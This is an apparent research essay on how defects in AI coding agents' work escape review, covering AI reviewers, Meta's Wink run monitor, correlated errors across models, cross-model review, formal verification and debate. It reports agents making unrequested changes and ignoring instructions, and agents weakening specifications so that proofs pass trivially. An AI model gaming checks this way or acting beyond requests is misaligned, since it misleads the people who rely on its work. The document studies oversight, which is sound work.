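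A reviewer can often confirm a surface error by running the code, but running the code doesn't show what the owner meant. Prioritising precision will therefore probably suppress more comments about misread intent and wrong assumptions than about surface errors. Trębacz and colleagues say that many apparent issues come from misinterpreting what the user wanted, and that a deployed reviewer should avoid claiming too much about intent. Under the formula, an uncertain comment can still be worth making if the possible loss is large. If the staff page would waste ten hours instead of one, raising the same 15 percent doubt would be worth about 76 minutes.

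OpenAI also tested the reviewer on issues that people had identified in the company's own code. At every reasoning budget, the reviewer found a smaller share of these issues in Codex's code than in people's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. One possible explanation is that Codex and the reviewer share a blind spot, since they are the same underlying model. Another is that the known issues in Codex's code were harder to find, since the two sets of issues were different.

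Giving the reviewer the whole repository and letting it run code increased the number of serious issues it caught and reduced false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests now need later bug fixes, but they give no numbers. Those numbers would be much better evidence that defects are not getting past review. They warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

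Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent after it introduced its AI reviewer. Engineers marked less than 1 percent of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true share of incorrect findings could be higher, because an engineer who doubts a finding can ignore it without marking it.

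The reviewer reported an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those of fewer than 50 lines. That is fewer than 0.75 issues per 100 lines in large changes and more than 1 per 100 lines in small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects per line, or the reviewer may miss more when it has more to read, as people do. Counts of findings alone can't distinguish these explanations.

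Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, says the reviewer looks for logic errors, security vulnerabilities, broken edge cases and subtle regressions. The list covers missing cases but doesn't mention checking whether a patch does what the person asked for. The reviewer's findings don't approve or block a pull request, so that decision stays with whoever normally makes it.

In an account of several faults in Claude Code, Anthropic describes a change that missed a case but still passed multiple human and AI reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by the company's own staff. The resulting bug appeared only in stale sessions, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They later reran the AI reviewer on the faulty pull requests. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic responded by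 letting the reviewer read additional repositories. The engineers already knew where the bug was, so the test doesn't measure how many similar bugs Opus 4.7 would find in ordinary use or how many false alarms it would raise.

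## Records and surveys from teams that use coding agents

When a defect gets past every check, as Anthropic's did, the team usually finds out because something goes wrong in use. Someone then fixes the code and often leaves a note about the cause. Unlike benchmark results, these notes describe failures on real requests, including vague ones.

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) lists 87 types of issue in AI-written code, including some that are not functional bugs. To compile the list, Bavota searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program) whose messages attributed the problem they fixed to AI-generated code, then read the 914 matches to discard false ones and classify the rest. Bavota also analysed 299 conversations shared by developers in which the AI tool appeared to have made a mistake with code, and interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers to check and extend the list.

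The list's 87 types show how varied these problems are, but not how common they are, since that would require knowing how many AI-written patches had no such problem. The search also depended on how people word their commit messages. It could find a commit if one of the shop's programmers wrote "fix prices, the AI thought they were in dollars", but not if the message said only "fix prices in export".

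Whether the agent is at fault for an error is also a matter of opinion. The programmer might blame the agent for the price error, while a colleague might say the owner should have mentioned cents. For this reason, Chillarege and colleagues avoided asking programmers where defects came from.

We also can't treat the 87 types as a list of errors that escaped review, because a programmer may commit a fix months after the team merged the faulty code, or ten minutes after the agent wrote it and before anyone reviewed it. Many of the shared conversations probably concern code that the developer was still working on.

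### Agents' runs at Meta

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what agents did while they worked, using records from a coding assistant that thousands of developers use at Meta. They first identified types of problems in hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" button, then had a language model look for the same problems in about 43,000 runs sampled at random from five weeks of use.

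The model flagged at least one problem in 29 percent of the runs. The table also gives separate figures for two models.

| Share of runs with the problem | Five-week sample | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Kept failing to use a tool correctly | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

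The first two problems are the closest to errors of understanding. Both were less common with Opus, the larger model, than with Sonnet, and together they made up a smaller share of the problems flagged, 56 percent compared with 66 percent. This is the opposite of the shift Karpathy described. But the two models worked on different tasks, and both are now far behind the best available.

These figures are not defect rates, because they include problems that may not cause defects in the code. An agent stuck in a loop wastes time and money but may never submit a patch. The category "Did not follow instructions" covers ignored constraints and forgotten details, which can cause defects, but also long-winded explanations, which don't. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80 percent of the model's flags to be correct, so up to a fifth could be false alarms. That requirement does not limit how many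 problems the model could miss.

The error types came from runs that users disliked, and users wouldn't dislike a run because of an error they hadn't noticed. If an exported spreadsheet listed a $19.99 book at $1,999, a user who never opened the file would have no reason to dislike the run. None of the types covers wrong assumptions about the code or its data.

Nanda and colleagues built a system, also called Wink, to correct agents during a run. Every few steps, a second model reads the record so far, including the user's messages, and adds an instruction if it finds one of the listed problems. In one run, a user had asked for a particular review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent started reading the code by itself. Wink added an instruction to use the tool, and the agent did.

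When Wink stepped in once during a run, the agent recovered 91 percent of the time. The rate was lowest, at 88 percent, for ignored instructions and unrequested changes. An AI judge counted an agent as recovered if it stopped the unwanted behaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps, so a recovered agent could still produce incorrect code.

Nanda and colleagues also turned Wink on for half of the traffic for 15 days. Engineers stepped in 4.2 percent less often per session in that half. The agents may have made fewer mistakes, or mistakes that were harder to notice. To tell which, someone would have to examine the code from both halves.

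### Rejected and reverted changes

Rejected pull requests are a limited source of information about agents' defects because projects turn down patches for many reasons. Someone else may have fixed the problem first, the maintainers may not want the feature, or a patch may be closed because nobody had time to review it. Even when a reviewer rejects a patch because of a defect, the rejection shows only what review caught, and the defects that review missed are in the patches that the project accepted.

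A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Reverts can be more informative because they often undo changes that a team had already accepted. Developers revert agents' changes because of wrong results, unintended side effects, and needless complexity.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that projects reverted 1.1 percent of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32 percent lower than for commits by people. This implies that projects reverted about 1.6 percent of people's commits.

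In the same study, the researchers also checked, for each bug fix by a person, whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They divided each agent's share of these preceding commits by its share of all commits in the project. An agent that made 20 percent of a project's commits but only 15 percent of the commits just before a bug fix would have a ratio of 0.75. In data with more than 60 million bug fixes, all three agents they examined had ratios below 1. This is good evidence that agents' commits don't lead to more bug fixes than people's do.

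However, the measure is unreliable when an agent's mistake is an omission. Suppose an agent changes how prices appear on one page of the shop and forgets three others. When a programmer later corrects those three pages, the previous commit to each file is probably somebody else's, so the agent's omission counts against another author. The measure also counts only fixes by people, so it leaves out any bug that the owner asks an agent to fix. Agents in these projects also did a disproportionate amount of maintenance and bug fixing, which may carry a different risk from building new features.

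Both measures also depend on someone noticing the defect. If agents' defects are harder to notice than people's, projects will revert and fix fewer of them.

### More code and more work for reviewers

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured changes in software production at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They used data on about 300 million events, such as code changes and completed tasks, from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineers' work. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet done so. The comparison is fair if software production would otherwise have changed similarly at both groups of firms.

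| Increase after adoption | AI assistants, which suggest code | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5% | 23% |

All three increases for agents were statistically significant, but for assistants only the increase in commits was.

Chen and Stratton counted completed tasks and projects in Jira, a program that teams use to track their work. Both counts rose slightly, but the changes could have been due to chance, and for agents the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The researchers also used machine learning to predict how long each task should take, and found no sign that firms were completing larger tasks instead of more of them.

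After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of pull requests needed revision. Since the number of pull requests also rose by 23 percent, the number needing revision must have risen by more than that. Longer pull requests probably explain only a little of the added review and revision, because the averages imply about 6 percent more lines per pull request.

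Agents' code may have contained more defects that reviewers could see, or reviewers may have been stricter with it. In either case, the extra revisions addressed problems that reviewers caught, and the number of defects they missed could have gone up or down.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that gains in coding only partly reached users. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that a 1 percent fall in the price of AI effort relative to human effort would increase its relative use by only about 0.25 percent. People's work, including review, therefore still limits how much software is finished.

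Review of open-source code seems to have changed differently. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents began contributing there. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews by 228 developers in repositories without agent activity changed in the same way, so working with agents may not be the cause.

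The comparison makes it unlikely that introducing agents into a repository caused the change. AI could still be a broader cause, since developers in the other repositories may have been using it privately or on other projects. If review has become more permissive everywhere, whatever the cause, more of the agents' defects may be getting through.

Awan did link agents to pull request descriptions that were 77 percent longer and to somewhat more testing by developers. Longer descriptions could help reviewers notice when an agent has misunderstood the request, but a description written by the agent may repeat the misunderstanding.

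Reviews became slower at the firms Chen and Stratton studied and faster in Awan's repositories. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Chen and Stratton estimated the effect of adoption by comparing firms, while the faster reviews in Awan's data were part of a general trend. Employees may also have to review whatever their colleagues submit, while volunteers can ignore a pull request or approve it quickly.

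### What developers report about checking

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for people who lead software teams. Forty-seven percent said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells a separate AI reviewer and benefits if this worries people. However, 82 percent said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

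In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 90 percent of 137 respondents said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it. Most (78 percent) read the code, and 35 percent wrote additional tests. In separate interviews with 20 people, 14 described testing the code and nine described having another AI tool check it, but only four described examining edge cases. Some of the others may test edge cases without mentioning it, but if few people try unusual inputs, code that doesn't handle them will often get through, even in teams that say they verify everything.

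Developers who use AI reviewers have also noticed gaps. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists problems with AI review, the first being comments that missed some important issues. Another is incorrect feedback from AI reviewers that had overlooked relevant code or documentation outside the pull request. A reviewer that overlooks such material could miss the shop's price error.

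These are again problems that somebody noticed. A developer can report that an AI reviewer missed an important issue only after finding it some other way.

### Defects that nobody noticed

For any class of defect, the number in a team's records is roughly

recorded defects = escapes × chance that someone notices × chance that they record it

The last two factors can differ from class to class, so the mix in the records can be very different from the mix of escapes. In the earlier invented example, 7.5 missing cases and 7.2 instances of misread intent from the newer agent escaped each month. Suppose users report 80 percent of the missing cases, because most of them cause crashes, and 25 percent of the misread intent, because the results usually look reasonable. The records then contain 6 missing cases and 1.8 instances of misread intent each month. Missing cases make up 77 percent of the records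 but about half of the escapes.

Records can also give the wrong impression of a trend. Suppose the next agent's missing cases more often produce wrong results instead of crashes, and users report only 40 percent of them. Recorded defects will fall 38 percent, from 7.8 to 4.8 a month, even though just as many defects escape. A manager could easily conclude that the new agent is much better.

Such a change is plausible. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) reports an experiment with statistical code in which agents removed almost all the failures that stopped a script from working, but only about half of those that gave a wrong value. People also tended to miss silent defects in the controlled experiments on human oversight.

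A patch merged last week has had less time to fail than one merged a year ago, so a new agent will look better than an old one unless researchers track patches from both for the same length of time. Some defects also appear only in rare conditions. For example, if an agent's code mishandles 29 February, the bug may go unnoticed for years.

Many organisations don't keep even this incomplete kind of record. In the LeadDev survey, only 22 percent of respondents said their organisation tracked defects that reached production.

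### A record that would give escape rates

To calculate an escape rate for one class of defect, a team needs two numbers: K, the defects its checks caught, and R, the defects still in the code afterwards. The escape rate is

R / (K + R)

The team can count K by logging every defect that its tests, tools and reviewers find, along with the defect's class. If the rate is meant to include the agent's own testing, the log must also cover errors that the agent fixed before committing.

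R is harder to measure because it includes defects that nobody has noticed. The team would have to thoroughly audit a random sample of merged patches. The auditors would need access to the whole code base and to the person who made the request, because otherwise they could not discover that "users" meant customers.

To find omissions, the auditors would also need to list everything the request called for, rather than start from the lines the agent changed. When someone later fixes a defect, the team should link the fix to the request that the agent failed to carry out. The three forgotten price pages would then count as the agent's omission, even though it never touched those files.

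Auditors will miss some defects too. One way to estimate how many is to have two people audit the same patches separately. If the first finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

For example, if one auditor finds 30 defects and a second finds 24, with 18 in common, the estimated total is 40. The second auditor found 18 of the first auditor's 30 defects, or 60 percent, so we assume that the second auditor's 24 findings are also 60 percent of the total. Together they found 36 different defects, which leaves about 4 that both missed.

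This assumes that the auditors miss defects independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, their findings overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. For example, if the code contained another 20 defects that neither auditor could recognise, the calculation would still give 40 when the true total was 60. Estimating each class separately helps if defects within a class are about equally hard to find. The team could also plant some defects of each class to see how many the auditors find.

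The audit would need to be fairly large. Suppose a team's checks caught 20 missing cases in three months, and an audit of a random tenth of the merged patches found 2 more. That suggests the merged patches contain about 20 in all, for an escape rate of 50 percent. But with a count of only 2, the true rate could easily be from about 11 to 78 percent. If the checks had caught 200 and the audit had found 20, the estimate would still be 50 percent, but the range would narrow to about 38 to 61 percent.

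One person working at the speed of Basili and Selby's professionals, about 80 lines an hour, would need 250 hours to audit 200 patches of 100 lines each. A second auditor checking the same patches would double the total hours. A thorough audit would probably take longer, since those professionals missed half the defects.

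## Scalable oversight: shared blind spots and independent statements of intent

An AI reviewer that sees only the code can't ask the owner what "users" meant, as a person auditing the shop's merged patches could. It can spot a contradiction, such as one function that treats prices as cents and another that treats them as dollars. But if the whole patch treats them as dollars, the reviewer has no reason to object, even if that is wrong. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that such a review compares the code with itself when it should compare the code with what someone wanted.

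Zietsman distinguishes between two remedies that people tend to confuse. A reviewer from a different model family may have different blind spots, so it may apply a rule that the coding model missed. A specification states the rule, which helps even if neither model would have applied it otherwise.

### Three experiments with unstated conventions

Zietsman tested this in three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece. AI models reviewed every function five times without a specification. Each function also had prewritten scenarios that a program can run as tests. A scenario gives a starting situation, an action and the required result. For the shop's export, a scenario might require an order stored as 1999 to appear in the spreadsheet as 19.99.

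The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year rule that ignored centuries. Claude found all five bugs in every review.

In the second, the bugs broke conventions of particular trades. Claude always found three of them, but Zietsman points out that the code contained clues, such as a hard-coded 365 in an insurance calculation. It found a mistake about startup shares in four of five reviews. It never found the fifth, a function that estimated interest rates along a straight line where bond traders use a logarithmic method. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the input was sorted but called the calculation correct.

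The third experiment compared four reviewers. The table shows how many of its five reviews found each bug.

| Planted bug | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Accepts an external cause as a patient's main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
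| Wrong order of weights in a ship number's check digit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Error in an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No reviewer found the medical-coding error, and only Gemini found the swapped fuel reserves. Claude stated in all five reviews that the swapped values were the correct aviation rule. In 19 of the 20 reviewer-bug pairs, the reviewer found the bug every time or missed it every time, so asking the same model again would have added almost nothing.

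The scenarios caught all 15 bugs, but whoever wrote them already knew what the bugs were. A team that had never heard of the medical rule wouldn't have written a scenario for it. The experiments are also tiny, and the four reviewers were not fully separate because Amazon Q runs on a Claude model. Small clues also affected the results, since Amazon Q's score on the gas function fell from five to two after Zietsman removed an unused import from it.

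These results show missing knowledge more clearly than they show a shared blind spot. The bugs were planted, so we can't use them to learn which mistakes Claude would have made as the author. A model that treats the swapped fuel reserves as correct would probably write them that way, but Zietsman didn't test this. The reviewers also saw only isolated functions, whereas in a real code base they might find the rule in another file.

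An accident in the second experiment suggests that a rule can help without being executable. In the first run, the comments describing each function stated the convention, and Claude compared the code with them, so Zietsman removed the comments and reran the experiment. However, Zietsman also cites work by Jin and Chen in which models often misjudged whether code met written requirements, and did so more often when the prompts were more elaborate.

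### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models agreed 42 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13 percent expected from random choice.

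Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. They had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. One reason is that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself.

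Picking at random is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They then calculated

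κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The expected share depends on how often each of the two models is wrong and how often the other 36 models choose each wrong answer. A κ of 0 means the pair agrees no more than expected. If the observed share were 25 percent and the expected share 10 percent, κ would be 0.17.

That is about the average for the pairs whose writing was most similar, as measured by how well a compression program could shrink their texts together. The average for the least similar pairs was 0.09, so models that write differently share fewer errors, but still more than expected. The adjustment may also understate the problem for oversight. If every model tends to give the same wrong answer, κ counts some of that agreement as expected, but a second AI reviewer would probably make the same mistake.

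Models from different developers can still make similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Their average errors on each question were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 after adjusting for extreme values, and models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families. On one set of questions, averaging all 15 models' estimates did not reduce their bias, though it would have cut the bias to about a quarter of its size if the errors had been independent.

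Evidence from code is less discouraging about mixing models. Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among three programs by the same model achieved 27 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44 percent when the programs came from different models. The strongest models' failures were also more distinct from other models' failures, the opposite of the trend Kim and Goel found. The difference may arise because strong models get only the most misleading multiple-choice questions wrong, or those with a faulty answer key, whereas a program can fail in many ways. Nogueira's models were also fairly weak by current standards, so it isn't clear which trend holds for today's coding agents.

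In Ron and colleagues' missile-launch experiment, agents from different developers shared a misunderstanding. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Among pairs of programs that both sometimes failed, 55 percent of pairs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65 percent of pairs from the same system.

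### Reviewers from another developer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review should come from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. New sessions of Claude and several models from other developers reviewed the pieces.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
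| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52%) |

(The last row leaves out one piece of work because a review failed. On the remaining 29 pieces, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 82 of 145 errors.)

The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews, but its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, whether or not its blind spots differed from Claude's. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. Song matched comments to errors automatically, partly by comparing the comments with Korean descriptions, and most of Claude's comments in this comparison were in English.

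Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors, more than the roughly 54 expected if the two reviewers had missed errors independently, so the covariance in the probability model was positive here too. Both reviewers were especially weak at finding missing functionality. On average, a Claude review found 19 percent of these errors and a GPT-5.4 review 21 percent.

A second model that can edit code can also make it worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and review each other's solutions. The reviewer saw the full problem but could not run the code, and it submitted the final version.

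| Author | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Claude's reviews greatly improved GPT-5.5's solutions, but the result was no better than Claude's own unreviewed work. On these problems, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than its independence. Every problem fully specified what the program should do, so we can't infer from this experiment how either model would handle a request like "let users export their orders".

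### Proofs of the wrong specification

Formal verification looks like a way around unreliable reviewers, because a proof checker doesn't rely on a model's judgment. It confirms that a program satisfies a specification for every input that the specification covers. In the form used by Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, the claim is

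for all s and t: if φ(s) holds and the program goes from s to t, then ψ(s, t) holds

Here s is the state before the program runs and t is the state when it finishes. φ is the condition a starting state must meet to count, and ψ is the condition the result must meet. The checker confirms that the claim follows from the rules of the programming language, but somebody still has to choose φ and ψ.

Suppose an agent writes a specification for the shop's export, with "the customer has at least one order" as φ and "the file has one row per order" as ψ. A patch that crashes for customers without orders can satisfy this specification, because φ excludes those customers. A patch with wrong prices can also satisfy it, because ψ doesn't mention prices. If the agent believes that the database stores dollars when it actually stores cents, it might add that each price in the file must equal the stored number.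 The proof would then guarantee that a $19.99 book, stored as 1999, appears as $1,999.

Zhai and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could find such gaps. They prepared 12 pairs of packages for small, well-known Python tasks. Each package contained a program, a specification and a proof. One package in each pair was sound, and the other had a deliberately inserted defect. All 24 passed the proof checker. GPT-5.6 Sol then examined each package separately, without knowing which were defective.

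The auditor found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. The calls for the other two audits failed and produced no report, but the auditor found both defects when the researchers retried them. Every audit it completed was therefore correct, though with only 12 defects, its true detection rate could be as low as about 76 percent.

Only three of the 12 defects were specifications that required too little of the result. Three others were proofs that relied on an unjustified shortcut, three were proofs about a program that didn't match the source code, and three used incorrect rules for the programming language. The auditor could find most of these by comparing the parts of a package. The tasks were also simple and well specified, so the auditor didn't have to work out what a shop owner had left unsaid.

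Agents also weaken specifications without being asked. In another of Zhai's experiments, agents wrote specifications for programs in a small language whose operators had unfamiliar meanings. In 31 of 124 attempts, the specification excluded inputs it should have covered. With expert-written procedures, the number was still 26. Some agents restricted the input so that a program's loop never ran, which made the proof easy. The benchmark caught these attempts because it had its own list of inputs that every specification had to cover.

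The same thing happened with real software. An agent had to prove that certain operations in Optimism, a blockchain system, fail while the system is paused. Its first proofs for withdrawals covered only an empty list of data, and it extended them to lists of one to ten items after the researchers gave it feedback. Zhai and colleagues also found a missing case in a specification itself. The specification was for splitting text into words, and it recognised only 4 of Python's 29 whitespace characters.

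A team could ask for two specifications and compare them, since a difference means at least one is wrong, but two specifications can also agree and both be wrong. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often this happens with AI-written specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25 percent of the time on one benchmark and 10 percent on another. Writing them in two different languages reduced these figures to 22 and 6 percent.

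### What critics and debaters assume about the judge

Research on scalable oversight has mostly tried to help a human judge notice problems. An early example for code is CriticGPT, which OpenAI researchers developed and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to rank AI-written critiques of that code. They then trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques that the contractors would rank highly.

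CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, typically for about 50 minutes each. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent problems than people did. Contractors who started from its critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

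The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person who checked the answer substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. Without a critique, second raters did so in 6 percent of cases. The first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the gap doesn't show how much reading a critique helps.

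CriticGPT, an earlier AI reviewer, read short pieces of code with no access to other files. It received the user's question along with the answer, and the contractors who ranked its critiques had a description of the bug. The method therefore assumes that the question conveys the goal and that the judge can recognise a defect once someone points it out. Later AI reviewers mostly share this assumption.

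Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, has two AI models argue for different answers in front of a judge. According to McAleese and colleagues, experiments with it have mainly used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judge has not read. The judge understands the question, and the debaters can quote the story to support their answers.

The shop's staff page reverses this arrangement, because the missing fact is what the owner meant, and the debaters have no text to quote that would settle it. If the owner is the judge, a debate could work very well, since one debater only has to mention that customers can't see the page. If the judge is another AI model or a contractor who has never spoken to the owner, the debate can show that "users" has two possible meanings but not which one is right, so somebody has to ask the owner.

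### Asking questions, reviewing plans and recording rules

An agent could ask the owner about ambiguities before it starts work. With the numbers used earlier for OpenAI's reviewer, a 15 percent doubt about "users" means an expected loss of nine minutes, so a question that takes the owner two minutes to answer is worthwhile. But asking only helps with ambiguities the agent notices, and many wrong assumptions are dangerous because the agent doesn't notice them. Claude was sure of the swapped fuel reserves in all five reviews, so an agent with the same belief would see no reason to ask.

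Reviewing the agent's plan could expose some of those assumptions if the plan spells them out. If the agent writes "copy the stored dollar amounts into the price column", the owner can correct the mistake in seconds, but if it writes only "add a price column", the owner will probably approve the plan and the mistake will remain.

In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, a simulated user read agents' plans, but the experiment also used vague first requests and several rounds of changes, so we can't tell from it how many errors plan review prevents. A direct test would compare the number of wrong assumptions in the finished code when agents get the same vague requests with and without a chance to ask questions or show a plan.

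Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, describe a way to record rules that people discover only after work has begun. The team keeps a written outline of its policies, called a sketch. When an expert sees a wrong result that the sketch doesn't rule out, the expert corrects it and explains why. If an authorised person approves the correction, the agent adds a general rule to the sketch and changes the code. The corrected case can also become a permanent test. If the agent can't tell whether it has permission to make a change, it must ask before changing any files.

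In the shop, the owner might notice a cancelled order in an export and remove it. The approved rule would be that exports leave out cancelled orders. A coding agent that received only the corrected spreadsheet might remove that one order and leave other cancelled orders in.

Castle and Rubeck tried the method on an invented application with GPT-5.4-mini. Eight of 14 cases led to new rules. They then tested three versions of the program on 21 cases the agent had not seen. The version based only on the corrected examples passed 14, the version the agent developed along with the sketch passed 16, and the version rebuilt from the finished sketch passed 17. All three passed the eight original cases, so the difference appeared only on the new ones. The result fits the idea that a general rule carries over better than an example, but a difference of three cases out of 21, with one model and one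 order of presentation, is weak evidence.

### Checking intent instead of lines

These methods support the popular argument that people should stop reading every line of AI-written code and instead check whether the agent is building the right thing. A person can read ten scenarios much faster than a 1,000-line patch. The owner also knows things about the shop that no model does, while Claude found the textbook bugs without help.

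The invented example of the newer agent, with 6 surface errors, 30 missing cases and 10 instances of misread intent, shows what the argument depends on. Suppose reviewers stop reading code and check only intent, so that they catch 80 percent of misread intent but none of the other defects. The table also shows the result if the team turns its scenarios into tests and these cut the share of missing cases that tests overlook from 50 to 25 percent.

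| What the team does | Surface errors that escape | Missing cases that escape | Misread intent that escapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads patches, as before | 0.1 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Checks only intent | 0.3 | 15.0 | 1.8 | 17.1 |
| Checks intent and tests the scenarios | 0.3 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 9.6 |

With these numbers, checking intent alone is worse than reading patches, because nobody catches the missing cases that get past the tests. It is better only if the statement of intent also improves the tests. Misread intent is usually more harmful than a missing case, so a team that weighted defects by harm might still prefer checking intent.

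It is doubtful that scenarios would catch so many more missing cases. People forget cases when they write specifications, just as agents do when they write code. Zietsman cites a survey in which Barr and colleagues concluded that a complete statement of correct behaviour is impossible for most real software. Some properties are also hard to put into scenarios, such as how the program behaves when part of a network fails, or whether a change fits a design that nobody wrote down. Zietsman would monitor the running program for the first and use AI review for the second.

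People may also leave the specification to an agent. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which an AI system wrote scenarios from descriptions of planned features in under five minutes, and staff said this often saved a full day of work per feature. Their job changed from writing scenarios to approving them. Approving scenarios is much easier than reading code, but omissions are hard to spot, because a list of nine sensible scenarios gives no sign that a tenth is missing. If the same model writes the scenarios and the code, it may leave the same case out of both. The owner could reduce this risk by writing down a few expected results before seeing the agent's list.

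Giving an AI reviewer the original request doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the reviewer may fail to use it. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 did equally well with and without the request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher without it. However, many of the planted errors were false statements or contradictions, which a reviewer can notice without knowing the goal, so the request was less useful there than it would have been for the staff page.

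The hardest problem is that people sometimes learn what they want by seeing what they get. Castle and Rubeck developed their method at a company where experts could recognise a wrong result before anyone could state the rule it broke, so no specification written in advance would have contained those rules. In such cases, the owner should look at the program's results as well as its specification. An owner who opened a spreadsheet of real orders would notice a $1,999 book without reading any code or scenarios. But to discover that the page crashes for customers without orders, the owner would have to try it with such a customer.
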